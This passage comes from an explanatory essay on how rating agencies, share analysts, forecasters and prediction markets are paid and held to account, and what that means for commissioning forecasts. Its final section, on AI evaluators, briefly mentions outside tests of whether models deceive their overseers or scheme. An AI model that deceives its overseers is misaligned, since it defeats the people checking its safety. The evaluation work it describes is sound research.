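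Reputation also does little to restrain a provider that has already lied often. If each lie has an independent 10 percent chance of exposure, a provider that has lied 20 times will probably lose its reputation anyway. One more lie raises the chance of exposure by only 1.2 percentage points, so the expected cost of lying falls from $2.3 million for the first lie to about $280,000 for this one.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, formally modelled the agencies' argument that reputation keeps them honest, and found that it does so only if enough of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. As a rough illustration, suppose an agency's complex business is worth *C* and the rest of its business is worth *S*. Inflating the complex ratings would bring in an extra 15 percent of *C*, but carries a 10 percent chance, after discounting, of losing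 everything. The agency stays honest only if 0.10(*S* + *C*) is more than 0.15*C*, so the rest of its business must make up more than a third of the total.

In the full model, an agency that earns most of its income from rating complex products is most likely to inflate its ratings when its reputation is very good, probably because being strict would gain it little more trust. A designer should therefore worry when a trusted provider starts to earn most of its money from a new kind of report that nobody can check yet.

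### Why investors rarely won in court

If reputation is too weak, the law can help deter false reports by letting the people who relied on them sue. For decades this hardly worked against US rating agencies, and most cases never reached trial. The agencies argued in court that ratings were opinions, protected by the First Amendment much like newspaper editorials. As Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) explain in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, an investor then had to prove that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate.

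Section 933 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to bring fraud cases against credit rating agencies. An investor now has to show only that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation.

Section 939G was tougher. When a company sells securities to the public, accountants and other experts whose work appears in its offering documents must consent to being named and can be liable for errors. An SEC rule had exempted the approved rating agencies, but section 939G abolished the exemption. The agencies responded by refusing consent.

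Companies selling ordinary bonds left the ratings out of their documents. Sellers of asset-backed securities, which are built from loans such as car loans and mortgages, could not, because SEC rules required them to disclose any rating that the sale depended on. The market for new asset-backed securities froze. The SEC quickly allowed these sellers to leave out ratings too, at first for six months and then indefinitely. Agencies kept rating the securities without facing the new liability, and investors kept using the ratings.

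The agencies won because nobody could replace them. A law that makes providers liable only if they consent gives them a veto, which is very powerful when the market can't operate without their reports. A designer who wants to impose liability should make it a condition of doing the work and have other providers ready in case the existing ones refuse.

### What S&P and Moody's paid

The US government had more success than private investors. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion under a law against frauds that harm banks. S&P argued that its public promises of independence and objectivity were "puffery", the kind of advertising claim that no reasonable investor relies on. The judge rejected this argument.

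S&P settled with the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia for $1.375 billion in February 2015. It did not admit breaking the law, but it agreed that concern for its relationships with issuers had influenced when it updated its rating models. Moody's settled a similar case for $864 million in January 2017. It acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than the one it published.

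These are large sums, but they came late. Discounted at 8 percent a year, S&P's payment was worth about $690 million in 2006, when the agencies were rating the worst of these securities. The three largest agencies together took in more than $6 billion in 2007. An agency in 2006 would also have had to consider that the government might never sue, or might sue and lose.

A regulator can act faster and take away business directly. In January 2015 S&P agreed not to rate one common type of commercial mortgage security for a year, and to pay the SEC more than $58 million, after the SEC found that S&P had loosened its rating method in 2011 without properly telling investors. Losing access to a market hurts even a provider whose clients cannot switch to a competitor. Dodd-Frank also lets the SEC suspend or revoke an agency's approval for a class of securities if its ratings are inaccurate.

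The SEC's power over methods is more limited. Bai (2010), in *On Regulating Conflicts of Interest in the Credit Rating Industry*, explains that a 2006 law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or rating methods. The SEC can punish an agency for departing from its published method but cannot order it to adopt a better one. Bradshaw judged in 2020 that the SEC office created to supervise the agencies had neither deterred misconduct nor enforced the rules.

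### A stricter standard in Australia

An Australian court went further by asking whether S&P had been careful rather than whether it had been dishonest. In 2006 S&P gave a AAA rating to notes designed by the Dutch bank ABN Amro. The notes were a bet on the credit of large groups of companies, and the size of the bet rose after losses. Local councils in New South Wales bought the notes and lost about 90 percent of their investment within two years.

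In November 2012 Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court ruled that no reasonably competent agency could have rated the notes AAA. S&P had accepted the bank's figure for how much prices in this market moved instead of calculating one itself. The court held that by assigning a AAA rating, S&P told investors it had reached its opinion with reasonable care and on reasonable grounds, so calling the rating an opinion was no defence. It also held that S&P owed the councils a duty of care, even though they had never paid it. S&P lost its appeal in 2014.

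A negligence standard like this one suits the problem better than a fraud standard. If Moore and colleagues are right that most bias is unconscious, investors will seldom find evidence that a provider knew its report was wrong. Under a negligence standard, they can instead compare the report with what a competent provider would have produced. The standard also covers a provider that did too little work. But courts need an accepted idea of competent work, which a new field may not have.

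### When penalties make providers too cautious

Investors sue over ratings that were too high, but hardly anyone sues over ratings that were too low. This can lead an agency to give lower ratings than it believes are accurate.

Suppose investors want an investment-grade rating to mean that the chance of default is below 2 percent. An agency earns $100,000 in future business by granting the grade, and expects to pay $5 million in legal costs if the borrower defaults. It will grant the grade when the chance of default is below $100,000/$5 million, or 2 percent, which is what investors want. Now suppose a new law raises the expected legal costs to $20 million. The agency's limit falls to 0.5 percent, and a borrower with a 1 percent chance of default gets a junk rating even though it meets the investors' standard.

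Dimitrov and colleagues looked for this effect in 26,625 rating announcements on the bonds of non-financial US companies between 2006 and May 2012. For companies with similar finances, the odds that a bond got a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Dodd-Frank Act as before. The odds of a false warning, defined as a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Bonds lost an average of 1.02 percent of their value when an agency downgraded them before the Act, and 0.65 percent after it.

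The effect was strongest where Moody's and S&P faced little competition from Fitch and so had the most future profit to protect. In those industries the odds of a false warning rose by a factor of about 8, compared with 1.35 elsewhere. Defensive rating explains this better than a general improvement in standards, which should have had the most effect where competition had made ratings too generous.

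These results depend heavily on the adjustments for companies' finances. The economy was recovering, so average ratings rose after the Act, and the raw share of false warnings fell from 45 to 39 percent. The definition of a false warning is also broad, since most junk bonds don't default in any given year, though the results held under stricter definitions. More importantly, no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so the study could measure the extra caution but not whether the Act prevented the more harmful mistake of rating a bad bond too highly.

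Other studies disagree about the Act. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, also used price reactions but found that ratings became more informative after the Act, except for very complex assets. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P gave US state governments higher and more stable ratings after the Act. States almost never default, so S&P may have seen little legal risk in rating them generously.

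If defensive ratings did become more common, borrowers were among those harmed. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies with no rating. The low-rated companies had the most to lose from another downgrade.

A designer can reduce defensive reporting by penalizing ratings or forecasts that are too low as well as those that are too high. The European Union's 2013 rules let both issuers and investors claim damages if an agency breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence. At least in principle, this lets a company sue over an unfairly low rating. The squared-error scoring rule described earlier also penalizes errors in both directions, and applying it doesn't require a court.

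### When a rule rewards the grade

Liability depends on someone having wanted an accurate report and been harmed by not getting one. When a law or rule attaches consequences to a private provider's report (regulatory reliance), there may be no such person, because an investor who gains from an inflated grade has little reason to sue.

Before the reforms, regulators used ratings for more than setting brokers' capital requirements. Bai notes that some issuers could use a shorter registration form if one approved agency rated their securities investment grade. Many countries also set banks' capital requirements based on credit ratings.

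Section 939A of Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to replace any reliance on credit ratings in their rules with another standard of creditworthiness. This was meant to make ratings compete on their usefulness to investors. The industry disliked the approach. When the SEC proposed a similar change for brokers in 2009, market participants objected that it would increase uncertainty and reduce confidence. Federal agencies were still removing references to ratings in 2013.

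US bank regulators had difficulty finding a substitute for credit ratings. Their 2013 capital rules gave nearly all loans to companies the same capital charge, whatever the borrower's quality. An inflated rating can't lower a uniform charge, but the uniform charge gives banks a reason to prefer risky companies, which pay more interest for the same capital. Private contracts also kept their references to ratings. Many loan agreements, for example, let lenders demand more interest or early repayment after a downgrade.

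Section 939A also applied only to federal agencies. The states regulate insurance in the United States, and their regulators kept using ratings for most bonds.

### Replacing ratings with loss estimates

Insurance regulators did stop using ratings for one kind of asset, mortgage securities. After the agencies downgraded thousands of these securities, life insurers faced a large increase in the capital they had to hold. In 2009 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses on each security backed by home loans. It later hired another investment firm, BlackRock, to do the same for securities backed by commercial mortgages.

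This removed the usual conflict of interest, because neither the bank that sold a security nor the insurer that owned it chose who assessed it. (PIMCO and BlackRock had a different conflict, because they were large investors in mortgage securities themselves.) But the regulators also made the capital charge depend on how a security's estimated value compared with its value in the insurer's accounts.

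Suppose a security is equally likely to end up worth $100 or $40, so its expected value is $70. An insurer that carries it at $95 should expect to lose $25 and needs a lot of capital. An insurer that has marked it down to $70 expects no further loss, so its capital charge is the lowest, about 0.4 percent, or 28 cents. But it still has a 50 percent chance of losing another $30. Capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected, and the new formula required almost none for that.

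Bo Becker and Marcus Opp's *Regulatory reform and risk-taking* estimates that the change reduced the capital insurers needed for these securities to less than $4 billion by 2012, compared with about $19 billion under the old system. Later work by Becker, Opp and Farzad Saidi found that insurers became more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. Insurers also became major buyers of new, riskier mortgage securities.

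Some of the saving was reasonable, since a rating doesn't account for losses that an insurer has already recorded. But the episode shows that an independent provider is not enough if the rule that uses its report is too lenient. The regulators stopped insurers from shopping for ratings, but then adopted a formula that gave insurers much of the leniency they would have sought that way.

### The dispute over private ratings

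For other bonds, insurance regulators still accept ratings from approved agencies, including private letter ratings. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to $478 billion in 2025, according to Drexler and Polacek. Much of this debt is private credit, in which companies borrow directly from investment firms instead of selling bonds to the public.

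The growth in ratings of private securities has come mostly from smaller agencies. The three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while specialised firms went from about 2,000 to 7,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor. The DESK reported that in the regulators' withdrawn study of 109 bonds, smaller agencies' grades averaged 3.01 notches above those of the regulators' own office, compared with 1.9 notches for larger agencies.

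Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, raise similar concerns in *The transformation of the life insurance industry*. They found that in late 2024, 23 percent of investments at insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private letter ratings, compared with 8 percent at other insurers. They warn that outsiders cannot check ratings they never see, which makes it easier to shop for a favorable one. They add that some European insurers set capital using their own internal ratings. Supervisors review the models, but nobody outside directly checks the ratings, so the temptation to inflate them remains even without private agencies.

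The agencies dispute the evidence and have a lot of business at stake. In December 2024 Fitch used the regulators' withdrawn data to argue that smaller agencies inflated private ratings. KBRA, a competitor, replied that Fitch was trying to break into the market.

In 2026 KBRA also challenged the Columbia professors who found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated bonds with the same grade. According to Private Equity Wire, KBRA compared their work with a stress test in which Fitch described downgrades of one to three notches across these bonds as "extremely severe" and unlikely. This comparison is not very reassuring, because the professors also found that agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often. A lack of downgrades could mean only that the agencies are slow to admit mistakes.

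The capital shortfall may be modest. Institutional Investor reports the professors' estimate that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more, or around 1 percent of the value of their privately rated bonds, if regulators treated those bonds like comparable public ones. The shortfall could be much larger than this average at the insurers that rely most on private ratings.

Regulators have tightened the rules on private ratings in stages. Since 2022 insurers have had to file the rating agency's report explaining each private rating. Since 2024 regulators have treated a bond without that report as roughly CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8 percent. The power to challenge private ratings, which had been delayed, was in operation by August 2026, according to draft minutes (NAIC, 2026). The NAIC's office can compare a rating with the ratings other agencies give similar bonds, and check whether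 the bond pays more interest than its grade would suggest. The second check uses the market's judgement without making capital requirements depend automatically on prices.

The dispute then reached Congress. Insurers controlled by the financier Mark Walter disclosed that they had failed to label more than $20 billion of loans as dealings with affiliated companies, and federal prosecutors opened an investigation. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether state regulators were keeping up. Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that in September the NAIC rejected the need for more federal control and cited its recent reforms, including the power to challenge ratings.

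Marc Rowan, who runs the investment firm Apollo, warned that states might loosen their rules to attract insurers. Apollo owns a large life insurer, so he is not neutral, but his concern is reasonable. An insurer that can choose its home state can shop for a lenient regulator, much as a borrower shops for a lenient rating agency.

The power to challenge ratings is also limited because it does not penalize insurers for seeking inflated ones. If the office overrules an inflated rating, the insurer only has to hold the capital it should have held from the start, so it still has good reason to seek one. The agency loses nothing either, unless clients stop hiring it.

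In an issue brief on the new power, the NAIC acknowledged that regulators were relying on the agencies "with no oversight" and said it was developing a way to vet them. Regulators could then stop accepting ratings from an agency whose grades they repeatedly overruled. That would threaten the agency's future business, which the reputation argument assumes it wants to protect.

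## Applying the steps to forecasters

Many forecasts can be checked within days or months. Economists who predict next quarter's growth soon learn how close they were, whereas a AAA rating may go untested until a crash. It is therefore easier to pay forecasters for accuracy than to pay raters for it, but few of the people who pay forecasters do so. A television channel wants viewers, a contest rewards whoever comes first, and a bank may employ forecasters partly to help it win other business.

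### Share analysts and the banks that employ them

Share analysts predict companies' profits and recommend whether to buy, hold or sell their shares. Analysts on the "sell side" work for banks and brokers, which give the analysts' reports to investors who trade through them. In the late 1990s many of these banks also wanted work from the companies their analysts covered, such as selling new shares or advising on mergers. Instead of paying for a favourable report, a company could reward the bank with a much larger fee for this other work.

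In 2001 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating the bank Merrill Lynch and its well-known internet analyst, Henry Blodget, and other regulators joined in. According to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, investigators alleged that banks based analysts' pay partly on the banking revenue the analysts helped bring in.

Ten banks settled in April 2003 for about $1.4 billion, and two more followed in 2004. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) gives the terms. Banks could no longer base analysts' pay on banking revenue, and bankers could no longer help evaluate analysts or decide which companies to stop covering. For five years, each bank had to give its customers research from at least three independent firms, and an outside consultant made the final decision on which research to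 buy. The banks had to publish their analysts' past recommendations and price forecasts so that investors could check them.

The settlement seems to have worked at the banks it covered. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque 2017) summarises a study that compared each analyst's recommendation with the median for the same share. Before the settlement, analysts were more favourable to companies that did business with their bank. This bias then fell by as much as 81 percent at the 12 sanctioned banks. The remaining bias came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, and it disappeared by 2009 as new analysts replaced them.

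At large banks outside the settlement, the bias stayed strong among both old and new analysts, although new industry rules covered them too. Larocque concludes that the punished banks expected larger penalties for biased research, and that the rules alone achieved little. But the settlement's terms were stricter than the industry rules in some respects, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of the penalties.

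The reforms had drawbacks. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, but neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Banking fees had corrupted research but had also funded it, and *Regulations and Brain Drain* found that after the reforms, star analysts at investment banks became more likely to leave the profession or go to work for investors.

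In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a court approved the change. Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, argues in *Time to Move On* that a 2015 FINRA rule deals with the same conflicts and also covers more than 250 other firms. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that ending the restrictions could corrupt research again. The bias Larocque describes at unsanctioned banks is a reason for concern, but the data end in 2009, before the FINRA rule existed.

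### When Europe made investors pay separately

The European Union tried a different remedy. Investment funds had been getting research from brokers in return for trading through them. The cost was hidden in trading commissions, which the funds passed on to their own investors. From January 2018, a law called MiFID II required funds to pay for research separately, either from their own money or from a research budget agreed with their investors. Funds could then see the price of research and refuse to pay it.

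Investors bought less research. Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019), in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, compared European companies with American ones from 2015 to 2018. The number of analysts following a European company fell by about 10 percent relative to the United States. The losses were among medium and large companies, especially those that already had many analysts and accurate forecasts. The remaining analysts each covered fewer companies, and their profit forecasts became more detailed and more accurate.

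In *Should information be sold separately?*, Guo and Mota (2021) also found that fewer analysts covered large companies and that forecast errors shrank. In their early figures, reported in IR Impact's *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality*, coverage fell by about 8 percent and errors by 18 percent.

Some of the improvement may have come from weak analysts dropping companies they covered. City, University of London's *Sell-side analyst coverage of European companies dropped significantly since MiFID II* describes a study in which analysts who dropped a company had made larger errors and been more optimistic than others. This seems to conflict with the 2023 version of the paper by Lang and colleagues, which found that more accurate analysts were more likely to leave the sell side for jobs with investors. Both findings could be true, because an analyst can drop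 a company without changing jobs. But if the best analysts moved to investment funds, the public lost access to their work.

Paying separately also didn't remove the temptation to please companies. In the 2019 version of their paper, Lang and colleagues found that analysts made more "buy" recommendations after the change, and lowered their profit forecasts so that companies could beat them more easily. Analysts who have to prove that their research is worth buying need information from managers, and managers prefer to talk to friendly analysts. Lang and colleagues also found that investors had less information overall, because better individual forecasts did not make up for there being fewer of them. Neither finding appears in the abstract of the 2023 paper, so both deserve less weight than the fall in coverage and the rise in accuracy.

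Even the fall in coverage is disputed. *MiFID II research unbundling* (2020), by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, found no significant change in the number of analysts making profit forecasts and judged that quality had already been improving.

The EU has since reversed the rule. In 2021 it let funds pay for research and trading together again for companies worth up to €1 billion, but few funds wanted to run two billing systems. *Directive (EU) 2024/2811* (2024) removed the size limit, and the new regime was due to apply from 6 June 2026. Britain had made a similar change in August 2024, according to its financial regulator, the FCA (2024). In a briefing titled *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald doubts that the EU's reversal will bring research back, because experienced analysts have left and funds have built their own teams.

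The EU dropped the rule mainly because of a shortage of research on small and medium-sized companies. This is an odd reason, since most of the studies found that larger companies had lost the analysts. A better argument is that small companies never had enough research, because few investors gain much from it. To address the shortage, the directive also lets companies pay for research on themselves, under a code of conduct. Research that doesn't follow the code must be labelled as marketing. But the directive lets the company decide whether to submit a report to the EU's public database, so a company could still withhold one it disliked.

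Each year, funds must now assess the quality of the research they use. During consultation, some people suggested making funds compare different providers' research. The European Commission left this out because ESMA had judged it too burdensome. That is a pity, since profit forecasts are easy to score and a public table of analysts' errors would cost very little.

### Forecasting to look able

Even forecasters with no client to please may report something other than what they believe, because a different forecast can make them look more able and help their careers. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2006 that forecasters who want to look well informed can shift their forecasts towards the consensus.

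Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 percent, and one economist has private evidence pointing to 4 percent. The evidence is about as reliable as the consensus, so the economist believes growth will be 3 percent. Clients who expect honesty would infer from a forecast of 3 percent that the private evidence pointed to 4. If growth then turned out to be around 3, as the economist expects, that evidence would look poor. The economist therefore forecasts 2.5 percent, so that clients will think the evidence pointed to 3.

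Clients may learn to expect this and stop taking precise forecasts at face value. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasts then become vague instead of slanted, much as secret bonuses made ratings coarse in Kovbasyuk's model. Ottaviani and Sørensen found the opposite problem in a contest where only the best forecast wins, because forecasters move too far from one another.

Forecasters can also look skilled by never changing their forecasts. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) models a politician who watches an election forecaster during one campaign and then decides whether to hire them for the next. Good forecasters get more reliable evidence, which tends to point the same way each week. Consistency would be a useful sign of skill if the politician could see the evidence, but the politician sees only the forecasts, and an unskilled forecaster can simply repeat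 last week's.

Deb and colleagues find that the best simple test ignores consistency and scores a single prediction, made at a well-chosen time. The table shows why timing matters by comparing two forecasters who receive new evidence each week. The good forecaster's evidence has an 80 percent chance of being right each week, and the poor one's has a 60 percent chance. Each predicts whatever most of their evidence so far supports, and the election result shows whether each was right.

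| Weeks of evidence | Good forecaster is right | Poor forecaster is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 21 | Nearly 100% | 83% | 17 points |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 2 points |

By the end of a long campaign almost everybody knows the answer, so a correct forecast on the last day is weak evidence of skill. The best time to test these two forecasters is after five weeks. Even then the poor forecaster passes two times in three, so a designer needs many questions to tell them apart. The model also covers only whom to hire. Someone relying on the forecasts wants to hear every change of mind, and so should not mark forecasters down for revising their forecasts.

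### Why the Weather Channel predicted too much rain

Weather forecasts are the easiest to check, but audiences can still bias them. J. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim (2008) compared the Weather Channel's forecasts with what happened at 42 US locations over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day, it rained only about 5 percent of the time. Its short-range forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were fairly accurate. Its forecasts more than six days ahead were unreliable, and the channel tended to avoid giving a 50 percent chance of rain in them.

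Bickel and Kim traced some of these errors to the channel's forecasting procedure. The writer Nate Silver, who interviewed people at the channel for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), attributes the bias towards rain to viewers' reactions. Viewers blame the forecaster if they get wet after hearing that rain is unlikely, but hardly notice if they carry an umbrella on a dry day. A forecast of 50 percent sounds indecisive to them.

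Saying 20 percent when the chance is 5 percent adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the expected squared error. If the channel had to pay $10,000 times its squared error, the exaggeration would cost it an average of $225 per forecast. But nobody charges the channel for inaccuracy, and its money comes from advertisers who want viewers. As with the pollution readings in Gujarat, viewers could correct for the bias only if it were always the same size.

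### Why a prize for the best score rewards extreme forecasts

A contest that awards a prize for the best score does not solve the problem, because a forecaster can often improve their chance of winning by giving a worse forecast.

Suppose ten people compete for $1,000 by forecasting one event, and they all believe it has a 70 percent chance of happening. The smallest squared error wins, and people who tie share the prize. If everyone says 70 percent, each gets $100. If one person says 100 percent instead, that person wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, for an expected $700. That person's expected squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.30, but the prize depends only on who has the smallest error.

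The others will notice and say 100 percent too. Then someone can do better by saying 0 percent, which wins the whole prize 30 percent of the time and is worth $300. The contest settles down when seven people say 100 percent and three say 0 percent. Each again expects $100, and nobody can gain by switching. All ten believe 70 percent and none of them says so. (The average of the ten forecasts is still 70 percent, but anyone who follows the winner's advice next time will be following someone who said 0 or 100.)

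More questions weaken the temptation. With 100 contestants, someone who says 100 percent every time beats 99 honest rivals about 4 percent of the time over 20 unrelated questions like this one, compared with 70 percent on a single question. That is still better than the 1 percent chance an honest contestant would have. According to *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021), the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, admitted to skewing his predictions.

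Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, propose a remedy that uses the scores to set the odds of a lottery. Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises if they score better than the average of the others and falls if they score worse. In the example, each honest person has a 10 percent chance. Someone who switches to forecasting 100 percent makes their expected score worse by 0.09, which lowers their chance to 9.1 percent. Since nobody's forecast affects the others' scores, each person has the best chance of winning when their own expected score is best, and under a proper scoring rule that means forecasting honestly.

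With only one question, the lottery is a poor way to find the best forecaster, because someone who knew the answer for certain would win only 12.1 percent of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This method requires many unrelated questions.

*WOMAC* (2025) avoids lotteries by scoring people against the combination of their competitors' forecasts that best fits the outcomes. This reduces the role of luck but, like peer prediction, could penalise someone who sees a mistake that all the others share. If the organiser doesn't need a single winner, it is simpler to pay everyone according to their score.

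*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020) and a longer paper by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen (2021) describe other problems with forecasting websites. Forecasters who want to rank near the top have a reason to withhold useful information or even mislead others. They can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. An honest forecaster expects a squared error of 0.25 on a coin toss but less than 0.05 on an event with a 95 percent chance, so an average forecaster can look excellent by picking safe questions.

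Comparing each forecaster with the crowd on the same question corrects for difficulty, but people can then choose to answer only the questions where they think the crowd is wrong. Metaculus, a large forecasting website, used to give points for almost any sensible forecast, so someone could climb its rankings by copying the crowd on hundreds of questions. It has since changed its scoring. An organiser can mostly prevent both problems by making everyone answer the same questions, and can encourage people to share information by scoring them as a team.

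### Prediction markets

A prediction market doesn't need an organiser to score forecasters. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a 40 percent chance. The public can see this price for free. A trader who believes the chance is 50 percent can expect to make 10 cents on each contract bought at 40 cents, and traders who are often wrong lose money.

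Nobody hires the traders, so a client can't threaten to replace them. But a trader may benefit from moving the price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins trades at 40 cents, the true chance is 40%, and a supporter wants the news to report 60%. If buying 100,000 contracts at an average of 50 cents would move the price that far, the supporter can expect to lose $10,000, which is cheap compared with television advertising. To keep the price there, the supporter has to buy every contract that better-informed traders sell at 60 cents. If they sell another million, the supporter can expect to lose $200,000 more.

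Markets with more informed traders should therefore be harder to manipulate. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested this by making random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a website that uses play money. The effects on prices faded but were still visible 60 days later, and were smaller in markets with more traders. The risk of losing a lot of money doesn't always deter people, either. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that a single trader had placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney on the Intrade market in the last two weeks of the 2012 US election. The trader, who lost about $4 million, may have been trying to make Romney look stronger or may just have made a bad bet.

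The reward for manipulating a prediction market's price grows as more people rely on that price. In December 2025 the television networks CNN and CNBC each agreed to use prices from Kalshi, a US prediction market, in their coverage.

Trading on inside information usually makes the price more accurate, but it causes different problems. In January 2026, shortly before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an account on Polymarket, another large market, bet about $32,000 that he would lose power. It made more than $400,000. A trade like this can reveal a military secret. Ordinary traders who keep losing to insiders may also leave, which reduces trading in the market. Worst of all, an insider who can influence the event may change it to win the bet.

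US law already forbids trading these contracts on information misused in breach of a duty, but the law is hard to enforce against anonymous accounts. After the Maduro bet, Representative Ritchie Torres proposed a specific ban for federal officials. In February 2026, Kalshi announced that it had punished an editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast for trading on what would happen in his videos. A market on when an AI company will release a product has the same weakness, because hundreds of employees may know the date and a few can change it.

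Markets also work badly for distant events. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening within ten years, and traders could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 in ten years if the event happens is worth 55 cents to them today, and the opposite contract is worth 6 cents. Traders gain by buying the first contract only below 55 cents, and by betting against it only above 94 cents, so nobody has a reason to correct a price between the two. Paying traders interest on their stakes reduces this problem, but few people want to research a bet that won't pay out for a decade.

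### Commissioning a forecast of a distant event

A client who wants to forecast when AI will reach some distant capability must therefore combine several methods. Suppose a government planning apprenticeships wants to know when robots will be able to do a plumber's ordinary work. The question needs a checkable definition of success, such as a robot completing 90 of 100 repairs in homes it has not seen before, to a standard that a panel of plumbers accepts.

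The forecasters should give the chance that this happens by each of several dates, such as the end of 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2040, rather than name a single year. Each date then becomes a yes-or-no question with its own score, and the first answers will be known within a couple of years.

An independent administrator, rather than the government, should choose two teams of about a dozen people with good records and different backgrounds. Forecasters should disclose any shares they own in robot companies and agree not to trade them around the time of publication.

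Each team also answers questions that resolve within a year, and explains in advance how the answers would change its long-range forecast. Suppose a team gives the event in its long-range forecast a 30 percent chance of happening by 2035. It also gives a 25 percent chance that by next December a robot will pass a simple test, replacing taps in unfamiliar homes. The team says its long-range forecast would rise to 45 percent if the robot passed and fall to 25 percent if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, since a quarter of 45 plus three-quarters of 25 is 30. In December, everyone can see whether the team changes its forecast as it said it would.

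The most useful short-term questions are the ones the teams disagree on. If one team gives the tap test a 60 percent chance and the other 10 percent, and the robot passes, someone who had trusted them equally should trust the first team six times as much as the second. If it fails, they should trust the second a little over twice as much as the first. This is only indirect evidence about 2035, because a team can be good at predicting tests and bad at predicting how quickly robots get from tests into homes.

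For the distant dates, the administrator can use reciprocal scoring, which scores each forecaster against the other team's median. But the COVID-19 teams agreed with each other and were still badly wrong about deaths, so these scores should decide only a small part of the pay. Forecasters who disagree with the median should be able to publish their own number and reasons without losing money.

Scores on the short-term questions can decide a larger part of each team's pay. But to make research worthwhile through scores alone, the client would have to make several times the cost of the research depend on them, as in the earlier example of a $20,000 investigation. It is cheaper to cover the cost of the research with a fixed fee, require each team to publish its reasoning, and give more of next year's work to the team with the better record.

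The administrator should publish every forecast and change, with the date and the reason. Both teams should submit their forecasts before seeing each other's, and the administrator should then publish them together. A forecast should count towards the score for every day it stands. A team that believes 50 percent but keeps its forecast at 75 percent to avoid looking inconsistent then adds 0.0625 to its expected squared error for each of those days.

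The government should pay the whole budget to the administrator in advance and see each forecast when the public does. It can point out factual errors in writing afterwards, but it can't delay or edit a forecast. If it cancels the project, the administrator publishes the forecasts made so far and the reason for stopping.

A client can still slant the wording of the question without interfering with any forecast. A robot maker that paid for the same project would prefer an easy test, because robots would pass it sooner, while a plumbing college would prefer a hard one. The administrator should write the definition, invite both sides to criticise it in public, and finalise it before anyone makes a forecast.

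## How AI evaluators are paid, chosen and published now

Forecasters can answer a client's question from public information, even if the client has slanted it, but AI evaluators often need to study something the developer owns.

Evaluators test what a model can do, how it behaves when it could deceive people, and whether the developer's safeguards work. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory experiments or carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, includes a July 2026 assessment of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its list of work, *Scheming research*.

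Anyone can test a model once it is on sale. But developers keep much of the best evidence private, including unreleased models, training records and logs of what models have done inside the company. Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs the developer's permission to see this evidence.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, depends on this permission. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company first received a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

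### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

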